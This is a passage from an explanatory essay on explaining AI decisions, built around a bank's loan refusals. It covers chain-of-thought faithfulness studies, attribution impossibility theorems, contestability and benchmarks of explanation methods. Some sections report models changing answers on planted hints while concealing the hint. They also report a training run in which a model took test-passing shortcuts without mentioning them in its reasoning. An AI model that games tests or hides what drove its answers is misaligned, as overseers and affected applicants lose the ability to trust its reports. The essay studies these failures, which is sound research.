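Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's answer, so they test its stated reasoning by introducing a cause themselves. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B". They kept the cases where the answer changed to the one in the cue. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought attributed the change to the cue. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

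One question was which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly chose Mississippian without the cue but chose Hohokam with it. In one response, the model said that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it simply asserted that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds, a fluent but false reason that could mislead an applicant.

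The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59 per cent of these cases, compared with 7 per cent for its non-reasoning counterpart. The other two reasoning models did so in 47 and 68 per cent. The rates depended heavily on the cue, falling to between 17 and 35 per cent when a black square marked the suggested answer and close to zero when the user asked "Are you sure?" About 1 to 5 per cent of answers would have changed anyway, while the cues changed roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the reasoning models' answers.

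### The 2026 figures

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also varied with the type of hint. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

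| Content of the hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Young's hints were more explicit, so these figures do not show that models have improved since 2025. The overall rate also depends on the scoring method, and a different procedure that first searched for key phrases put it at 82.6 per cent.

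Young's comparison of the reasoning with the final answer matters more to someone in B's position. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but nobody had asked them to list their influences in the answer, so part of the gap may arise simply because they kept their answers short. Either way, if the bank keeps the notes and sends B only the letter, B may receive the less informative text.

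The hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but a system that handles loans also gets information from databases and files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models with public weights on cues about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool call's result, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. They counted the reasoning as open only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer.

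All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool or when the preference was implicit. Answers that followed the preference without such a statement were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the cue came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The study was about preferences rather than credit records, but B's false default would also reach the bank's system through a tool, in this case a database query.

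*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticises hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that checking for mentions of the hint can mislead when a model mentions one that did not influence it. This is a fair objection to treating the rates as a complete measure of faithfulness, since reasoning can leave out one influence and describe the others correctly. For accountability, though, the missing influence may be the one that matters, for instance if it was B's postcode.

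The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined 15 leading models and found signs that the form of a question often biased them towards an answer, which they then produced reasoning to support.

### Google's analysis of training on written reasoning

Developers can make written reasoning less faithful by training on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training on written reasoning by analysing a small existing run that was not part of any production model. The analysis concerns shortcuts, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety and security for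 the model.

Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a further passage from the report, according to which signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by its written reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

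If training penalises shortcuts that appear in a model's reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and training rewards both equally. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop in such discussion. The result comes from one small run, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

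Ordinary grading can create similar pressure. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to grade pairs of responses, and it preferred those that hid the influence of a cue. If the bank penalised notes that mentioned postcodes, its system could stop mentioning them but still use them.

Future models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

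### Checking a justification without trusting it as a cause

The bank should therefore not present the model's account as the reason for a refusal without testing it first. The account is evidence about the cause, and it is stronger evidence when the developers did not train the model on how its reasoning looked. But a justification can be useful even if it does not report the cause.

Suppose B reads in the letter, "Your record shows a default, and our policy excludes anyone who has defaulted in the past six years." B can check the record and find the false entry. The loan officer can check whether the policy exists and whether it has exceptions. Neither check depends on what happened inside the network, and either could overturn the refusal.

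If both statements are true, the bank has a possible justification for the decision, but it has not ruled out that the system refused because of B's postcode. To test that, someone with access to the system could change only the postcode, run the application 30 times with each postcode, and compare how often the system refuses.

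## What has been proved about the limits of explanations

Explanation methods are meant to show people what affected a decision without requiring them to test different inputs on the model. Researchers have proved several theorems about when this fails. Each theorem covers every model that meets its assumptions, so it applies to the bank's model if those assumptions fit the model and what the reader knows about it.

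### Inferring the effect of a change from an attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if an attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are, nobody can rely on a feature's attribution to infer whether increasing that feature would have raised the score. For example, an applicant whose letter gives income an attribution of −20 will probably conclude that a higher income would have raised the score, but the attribution doesn't establish this.

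Suppose a bank scores people on income alone. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 40, and the reference applicant, who earns £60,000, scores 60. Completeness requires income's attribution to be −20, the difference between the two scores, regardless of how the model scores the incomes in between. A letter explaining the decision with this attribution would therefore be the same whether the score rises steadily between those incomes or dips to 30 at £35,000 before rising. A £5,000 raise would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second.

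Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's task as a hypothesis test. The reader has two hypotheses about what the output does as one feature moves slightly away from its actual value, for example that it rises or that it falls. They see the attribution and choose, tossing a coin if they like. Specificity is the chance that they choose "rises" when the output does rise, and sensitivity is the chance that they choose "falls" when it does fall. Both figures refer to the model on which the reader does worst. The theorem is

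$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A reader who ignored the attribution and guessed "falls" 30 per cent of the time would have a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. That reaches the limit, so reading the attribution cannot guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof generalises the income example. Bilodeau and colleagues build a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen number as its attribution by adjusting the model's output further away, where the reference cases are. Two models with opposite behaviour near the applicant can therefore have the same attribution, and a reader who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart.

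The theorem applies only when the feature has many possible values and some reference cases lie outside the range of changes in question. The class of possible models must also include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of ordinary size can represent. The theorem does not apply to linear models, or to the four-row loan table, where each feature has only two values. The −20 is still the correct difference from the reference applicant. A reader who already knew that the score always rises with income would not need the attribution to learn the direction.

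As a result, two common inferences are invalid: that increasing a feature with a positive attribution would increase the output, and that changing a feature with an attribution of zero would make no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result. The plain gradient is a better guide to the effect of a small enough change, because it measures the rate of change at the applicant's own position.

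### The tests on eight datasets

A worst-case theorem might apply only to very unusual models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary ones. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and running the network again.

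SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, LIME and gradients sometimes did much better, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The image tests may have been too strict, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually read a heat map by region.

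The proposed remedy is to query the model repeatedly. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network responds to a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray, and knows a limit on how fast the output can change. With about 20,000 evaluations, the analyst would detect an output change of more than 1 per cent over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. These queries also require access to the model, which an applicant with only a decision letter does not have.

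### Extending the result to other local methods

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) set a weaker requirement for explanations. The reader starts with a class of models the bank might be using. After learning the decision, the reader can rule out the models that would have decided otherwise, and the explanation may allow them to rule out more. The explanation is informative if, on some random sample of other cases, the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before.

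| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited, or the precision is 100% |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The depth is limited, or no closer case gets a different decision |

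The proofs again rely on the model's flexibility, because changing a sufficiently complex model in small regions can produce the required explanation without changing its outputs for anyone in the sample. If the bank disclosed that its tree had at most six levels, a SHAP explanation would become informative in this sense, although it might still rule out very little.

The definition concerns what an explanation reveals about other people's cases, but applicant B, the high earner with a false default on record, needs to know only about their own. "With a clean record, you would have got the loan" describes B's case, even though it may reveal almost nothing about how a complex model treats anyone else.

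All of this assumes that the explanation is genuine. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how outsiders could detect explanations that a provider made up. They describe a local explanation as a simple rule plus the region of similar cases where the rule should match the model. An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations needs several people in the same region to check the match. If a region contains one applicant in a million, an auditor with 10,000 files will usually find nobody else in it.

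Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that an auditor needs more files as the regions shrink, and with many features the regions are often extremely small. They conclude that applicants could not verify their letters by pooling them, and that an auditor would need fuller access to the model. Their framework does not cover Shapley values, which come with no such region. *XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results for a different task, auditing the model itself. In its experiments, explanations greatly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, but the paper left incorrect explanations to future work.

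### Correlated features and the order of reasons

A bank that lists "main reasons for refusal" has to put them in order. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no order can have three properties that people would want from it. The order is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a larger attribution. It is stable if it stays the same when the bank retrains the model. It is complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom for attributions. Caraker and colleagues also describe Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, because SHAP has both.)

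The theorem depends on there being many equally good models for the same data (the Rashomon effect). Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. Caraker and colleagues assume that for two correlated features $j$ and $k$, training can produce models $f$ and $f'$ with

$$\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)\quad\text{and}\quad\varphi_k(f')>\varphi_j(f')$$

Let $j$ be income and $k$ the ratio of debt to income, which are often strongly correlated in lending data. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for $f'$. But the debt ratio is more important in $f'$, so a faithful ranking must put it first. Starting with the debt ratio leads to the same contradiction.

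Correlation makes this kind of disagreement likely because a model can get much of the same information from either feature. In gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of small trees, the model gets most of the shared information from whichever feature it happens to use first, so it has less to gain from the other. However, the theorem assumes the disagreement, and correlation alone does not guarantee it. Caraker and colleagues derive it for features that are interchangeable in the data, and the order is the "coin flip" they describe only for such features. Two correlated features with clearly different effects might keep the same order in every model.

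Caraker and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The full project has 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, but the central theorem uses none of the axioms and assumes only that models disagree. The work also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms for the other results. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from that assumption, but someone still has to check whether a particular bank's models disagree.

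In public datasets, models that differ only in their random seed often rank correlated features differently. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosting models on each of 77 datasets, changing only the seed, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. In 68 per cent of the datasets, there was at least one pair of correlated features that more than a tenth of the models ranked in the opposite order from the rest. These rankings were for whole datasets, but explanations of a decision about one applicant would conflict in the same way if equally good models ordered the reasons differently.

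The theorem's limit does not apply if the features are uncorrelated, training always produces the same model, or the procedure has a built-in preference for one feature. The bank could also avoid the limit by giving up complete rankings. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions from many models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. In their simulations, averaging 25 models cut the rate at which pairs of correlated features swapped places from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent.

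Whether a tie is better depends on the question. Someone asking why the deployed model refused them needs a ranking that is faithful to that model, even if a retrained model would have given a different one. But a regulator who wants to know which factors generally drive refusals should not rely on a ranking that changes with the random seed.

Attributions can also mislead people about the world even when they describe the model correctly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports proofs that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help the model correct another input. Suppose income data includes one-off bonuses that are unrelated to repayment. A model that predicts repayment might subtract the bonus to recover regular pay, so the bonus would get a negative attribution. The attribution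 describes the calculation correctly, but a loan applicant could wrongly conclude that people with bonuses repay less often.

### Four levels of contestability

These theorems concern what people can learn about a model. A refused applicant also needs to know whether the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge the decision by the lender's own standards. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that someone with features $x$ will repay, and $\tau$ the threshold above which the bank lends. The bank has only the model's estimate $\hat p$ and the recorded features $\tilde x$, which may be wrong. The correct decision $d$ and the actual decision $\hat d$ are therefore

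$$d(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ p(x)>\tau,\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=1\ \text{ if }\ \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$$

where 1 means a loan, and anything at or below the threshold means a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which something may be wrong, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether this person would repay | Facts the model did not consider |
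| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given this person's true features | False feature values, or disagreement among equally supported models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for some similar case | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for some similar case | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

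If the threshold is 50 per cent, an applicant who had a 40 per cent chance of repaying and would have repaid has a normative complaint but not an epistemic one. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside complaints about the standards themselves, so if applicant A, whose default is genuine, thinks the bank's policy is unfair, none of the four levels covers that complaint.

### Why explanations point only to an error nearby

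Theorems 1 to 3 combine an explanation with a human rule of thumb and assume that the rule is correct. In one of their examples, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would expect very similar applications to get the same decision. If that is right here, one of the two decisions must be wrong, which is Theorem 1. But the error could be the approval of the larger loan. (The model was a deep decision tree with an accuracy of 68 per cent. About 70 per cent of the borrowers in the data were good risks, so approving everyone would have done slightly better.)

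Theorem 2 applies when LIME gives a feature a negative weight although the true probability rises with that feature, or the reverse. If LIME's error is small enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for at least one nearby case. If the model were right about every nearby case, its estimates would rise with the feature too. A falling line cannot fit rising values better than a flat line, so LIME's error would be large. The proof assumes that LIME varies the features independently.

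Theorem 3 concerns anchors. Suppose an anchor for refusal has a precision of 95 per cent, so the model approves only 5 per cent of the nearby cases the anchor covers. If a sound rule requires approval for more than 5 per cent of all nearby cases, and the anchor covers every case that requires approval, the model must be wrongly refusing some of them.

Freiesleben and colleagues use an invented model to show that each of these conflicts can occur even when the decision about the applicant is correct. The model has one feature, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the applicant's true chance of repayment. The bank should lend to applicants at 0.5 or above. The model's estimate rises from 0 to 1 at the feature's midpoint and then falls back to 0, so the model approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75.

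The model refuses a loan to an applicant at 0.2 and wrongly approves a similar applicant at 0.26. The decisions are inconsistent, but the refusal is correct. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as the feature rises. The estimate should rise instead, but the model is still right to approve everyone near 0.6.

The argument about anchors is weaker. In the counterexample, the model correctly approves an applicant at 0.55, and an anchor covers everyone from 0.25 to 0.75. The correct rule is that the bank should refuse anyone below 0.5, which does not apply to this applicant. If a correct rule did apply to an applicant and the bank's decision broke it, the decision would be wrong, and the applicant could show this without an anchor. Applicants rarely have such a rule, since even a very high salary may not be enough for someone with large debts.

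### Disagreement among equally supported models

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about one person among models that are equally accurate overall. Freiesleben and colleagues also require the models to come from the same selection process, so that they differ only in choices such as the random seed and the bank has no good reason to prefer one. Theorem 4 states that for a model drawn at random from this process,

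$$P\big(\hat d(x)\ne d(x)\big)\ \ge\ \min\big\{P(\hat d(x)=1),\,P(\hat d(x)=0)\big\}$$

Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 35 approve an applicant while 65 refuse. Either the 35 approvals or the 65 refusals must be wrong, so at least 35 of the models are wrong about this applicant, and the estimated lower bound on the chance of error is 0.35. Estimates from a limited number of models tend to be slightly too low. The theorem assumes that the applicant's recorded features are correct.

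The 35 per cent probability refers to drawing a model at random, before anyone knows what it will decide. Once the bank has used one model and refused, the theorem does not give the chance that this refusal is wrong.

A 35 to 65 split among the models is a good reason for the bank to review its decision, because the refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model. It is a weaker reason to approve the loan, since most of the models still reject the application. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants about such disagreement, which applicants could not discover themselves. The bank would have to train the extra models, and should choose them without looking at the applicant's data.

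### False data and what-if access

Applicant B's case falls under Theorem 5. Suppose the model makes correct decisions when it gets correct data. If a person can prove that their true features are $x$ and not the recorded $\tilde x$, and the model decides differently for $x$, then the original decision was epistemically wrong. The proof takes one line:

$$\hat d(\tilde x)\ne\hat d(x)=d(x)$$

B's recorded features score 30 and B's true features score 60. The threshold is 50, so correcting the record turns the refusal into a loan. A bank could resist this conclusion only by arguing that its own model is wrong about high earners with clean records. However, correcting a false entry does not always change the decision. If A's default had also been a clerical error, A's corrected score would be only 10, and A would still get no loan.

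B needs the recorded data, proof that the default is false, and the model's output for the corrected file. To provide that output, Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, which lets people run the model on a limited set of relevant inputs they choose.

A counterfactual explanation such as "With a clean record, you would have got the loan" could also give B the what-if result B needs. Theorem 1 limits what a counterfactual shows when B has only the intuition that similar people should get similar decisions, but if B can prove that the record is false, the same counterfactual is enough to overturn the refusal. What-if access has the advantage of letting B choose the question. A bank with a more detailed model could send B a counterfactual about income and never mention the record.

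### Evidence the model did not consider

A decision can be correct given the model's features but wrong about the person. Freiesleben and colleagues call further facts "overruling evidence" if they would change the correct decision. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces drafts and a version history. Applicant A might show that the default happened during a long illness and the debt has since been repaid. If these facts raised A's true chance of repayment above the threshold, the bank would have reason to reverse its decision even though every entry in the file was accurate.

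They support this with Theorem 6, which states that using extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the probabilities are exactly right with and without it. Their proof works for a threshold of 0.5, but the result can fail for other thresholds. Suppose a bank lends only above 80 per cent, and a group of applicants each have an 85 per cent chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and on average 15 per cent of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into halves with chances of 75 and 95 per cent. The bank now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and its average error rate rises to 40 per cent.

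That bank may still want the evidence, because defaults fall from 15 per cent of the group to 2.5 per cent, and its high threshold means that it considers a default worse than a lost customer. But it could not cite Theorem 6 to claim that its decisions had become more accurate.

The bank will rarely have a model that can process A's medical history, so A has to explain why the illness matters, and an employee has to judge whether it changes the risk enough to change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, and they assume that both sides want loans to go to people who will repay. They don't say who should provide the evidence or mediate when the bank and the applicant want different things.

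## Tests of explanation methods on trained models

Impossibility theorems describe the worst case. To see how explanation methods behave on ordinary models, researchers have to test them, and they have often not done so carefully. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods. One in three of those papers used anecdotal evidence to evaluate the explanations.

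### Scrambling the model's weights

A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph can seem to explain why a neural network chose the label "bird" even if the map has little to do with the network, because a person would also look at the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random numbers and producing the maps again. This replacement destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a lot.

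"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods by scrambling networks layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights were left. The tests used a large network that recognises objects and smaller ones that recognise handwritten digits or clothes. One measure of similarity between maps was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

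The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did too. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, software that finds outlines in a picture without using any model.

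With integrated gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible after much of the scrambling, largely because the method multiplies by the pixel values. However, the pattern of which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it disappeared almost immediately, a change that anyone judging the maps by their shape would have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images and had to guess on new ones. Integrated gradients still showed the shapes of the digits. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem with tabular data on breast cancer. SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels, which had 36 per cent accuracy. Each set of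 explanations may have been correct for its own classifier, but a reader could not have used them to tell which classifier worked.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of scrambling depend on the images and the task. In its tests, each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. This is a good reason not to reject guided backpropagation on the original test alone, but it does not make a map's appearance stronger evidence.

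Researchers still use the scrambling test on new methods. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps from one method, SplitLRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after three layers were scrambled. The method in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) did better, with a correlation of 0.09 after the first layer was scrambled, but scrambling only the fourth layer left it at 0.92. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task.

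### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded if the methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs, but not if only the numbers assigned to features differed, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

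Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Suppose one method ranks the main reasons for a refusal as income, default and debt, and another ranks them as default, income and debt. Feature agreement is 3/3 because both methods name the same three features. Rank agreement, which also requires the same position, is 1/3. If the second method also shows debt counting in the applicant's favour, sign agreement is 2/3, and signed rank agreement, which requires the same position and sign, is zero. The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the user chooses.

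Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features, compared with seven for COMPAS. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

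Some of the higher figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Feature agreement on the COMPAS data was measured on the top five of seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but integrated gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

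Krishna and colleagues studied how people settle these conflicts by showing 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67 per cent of the time it was an option, and the least popular method 7 per cent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation may be surprising when the model is doing something it shouldn't.

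The paper's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of practitioners used arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements. That figure is based on 14 people who had encountered the problem at work. Seven had their own rules of thumb, five had no method and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Rawal and colleagues show four explanations of one prediction that a patient has diabetes. The patient's body mass index (BMI) counted against diabetes in the SHAP explanation and towards it in the LIME explanation. These could both be correct if the patient's BMI was below average but a higher one would have raised the predicted risk. A patient who saw only one of these explanations would not know whether it described the effect of having that BMI rather than an average one, or the effect of raising it.

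Rounding the inputs can change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped numerical inputs into ranges without changing the model. This changed the predicted class in at most 5.8 per cent of cases. But in 45 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the conditions, SHAP attributions changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the same explanation.

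### Models with known answers

Testing explanation methods on a model whose workings are known can show which method is right. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that the "true" explanation can mean either what causes the outcome in the world or what the model uses. Their tests use the second meaning.

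In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour. All the explanation methods they tested did well on a simple weighted sum. The methods had more trouble with features that cancelled each other out or outputs that changed abruptly. When one feature's weight depended on another, as with the effect of a default in the loan model, integrated gradients matched the expected scores exactly, while LIME and Kernel SHAP did not.

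However, even complete knowledge of a model does not determine which importance scores are correct. Lee and colleagues mostly calculated the correct scores by replacing an input with a reference value and measuring the change. The successful loan applicant, who has a high income and a clean record, scores 60. Replacing the high income with a low one lowers the score by 50 points, and replacing the clean record with a default lowers it by 30. The Shapley values are 40 and 20 if the reference is an applicant with neither advantage. A benchmark that treated 50 and 30 as the truth would mark the Shapley values as wrong, even though they were calculated correctly.

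The tests also exposed a bug in Captum, a popular software library. Captum applied one step of the DeepLIFT method in the wrong place, which gave an average error of 62.9 on a network where the correct procedure gave zero. An organisation could therefore choose a reasonable method and still give wrong explanations because of a bug in the software.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods on bird silhouettes, on time series made from the birds' outlines, and on artificial tabular data with three features. For the birds, they scored the importance of each part, such as the wings, by removing it and measuring how much the network's output changed. The training data included birds with missing parts, so these images were not a new kind of input for the network. The table below shows how closely some of the methods matched these scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

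| Method | Bird silhouettes | Time series | Artificial table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.98 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | 0.34 | 0.52 | Not tested |

No method did well throughout, and the ranking also depended on the measure. LIME scored lowest for silhouettes in this table but highest on a measure of how well a method separates important from unimportant regions.

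The gradient method was bound to score well on the artificial table, where it got 0.98. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a feature's importance there as the change in output when the feature falls by one step out of 100, which is almost the definition of a gradient. An applicant who wants to know why someone else got a loan is asking about a much larger difference than one step. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also warn that artificial data may not capture the complexity of real cases, and they recommend using such benchmarks to supplement tests in real applications.

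### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Imperfect explanations can still help a developer. Lee and colleagues trained image networks to recognise shapes. About 95 per cent of the attribution fell on the shape when every shape appeared equally often on every background, but only about half did when certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds. A developer who saw this could suspect that the network was relying on the background, test the idea and fix the training data.

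Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative setting, because everyone involved wants the system to work well. Their other examples are scientific research and, to some extent, medical diagnosis. In an adversarial setting, the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to challenge the decision, while the bank wants it to stand. An explanation produced in one setting can later be used in the other. A heat map that helped a doctor and a developer improve a system could become evidence in a dispute with a patient after a wrong diagnosis.

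When explanation methods disagree in an adversarial setting, the bank can select the method, its parameters and the reference data, and can defend each choice as reasonable. For example, a SHAP explanation that compared applicant B with other high earners who had defaulted would hide the false default without including anything untrue.

Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in the German credit data, so a lender required to give one could choose any of them. The researchers also constructed a small example with two groups of people, in which comparing a person with everyone instead of only their own group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

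The provider can also influence the explanations through its choice of model. Two models of diabetes data agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On the credit data, for a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different attributions are not conclusive evidence that two models work differently. Even so, an applicant would receive different reasons depending on which model the bank chose.

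Providers can also make explanations that deliberately mislead people.

### Testing decisions directly

To check the bank's explanations, an outside examiner needs to be able to run cases through the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions. For example, a regulator that suspected discrimination could assemble its own applications and compare how often the model approves men and women. The regulator can design this test to look for discrimination, which the bank has no reason to reveal in the explanations it chooses.

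An examiner could submit all four possible applications to the loan model and see that only high earners with clean records get loans. An explanation would add only the scores. But a model with hundreds of inputs has far too many combinations to try, and an explanation might suggest which ones to test. Bordt and colleagues therefore go too far when they call explanations useless to anyone who can query the model. Testing the model would not reveal B's false default, though, because that error is in B's file.

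Bordt and colleagues also consider an examiner who has the source code and training data. This examiner could check whether the bank implemented its explanation method properly and retrain the model with other settings. But it would be hard to show that the bank's settings were wrong if the model performed well, and few examiners have the staff to investigate a system that a large team built.

### Standard methods and independent examiners

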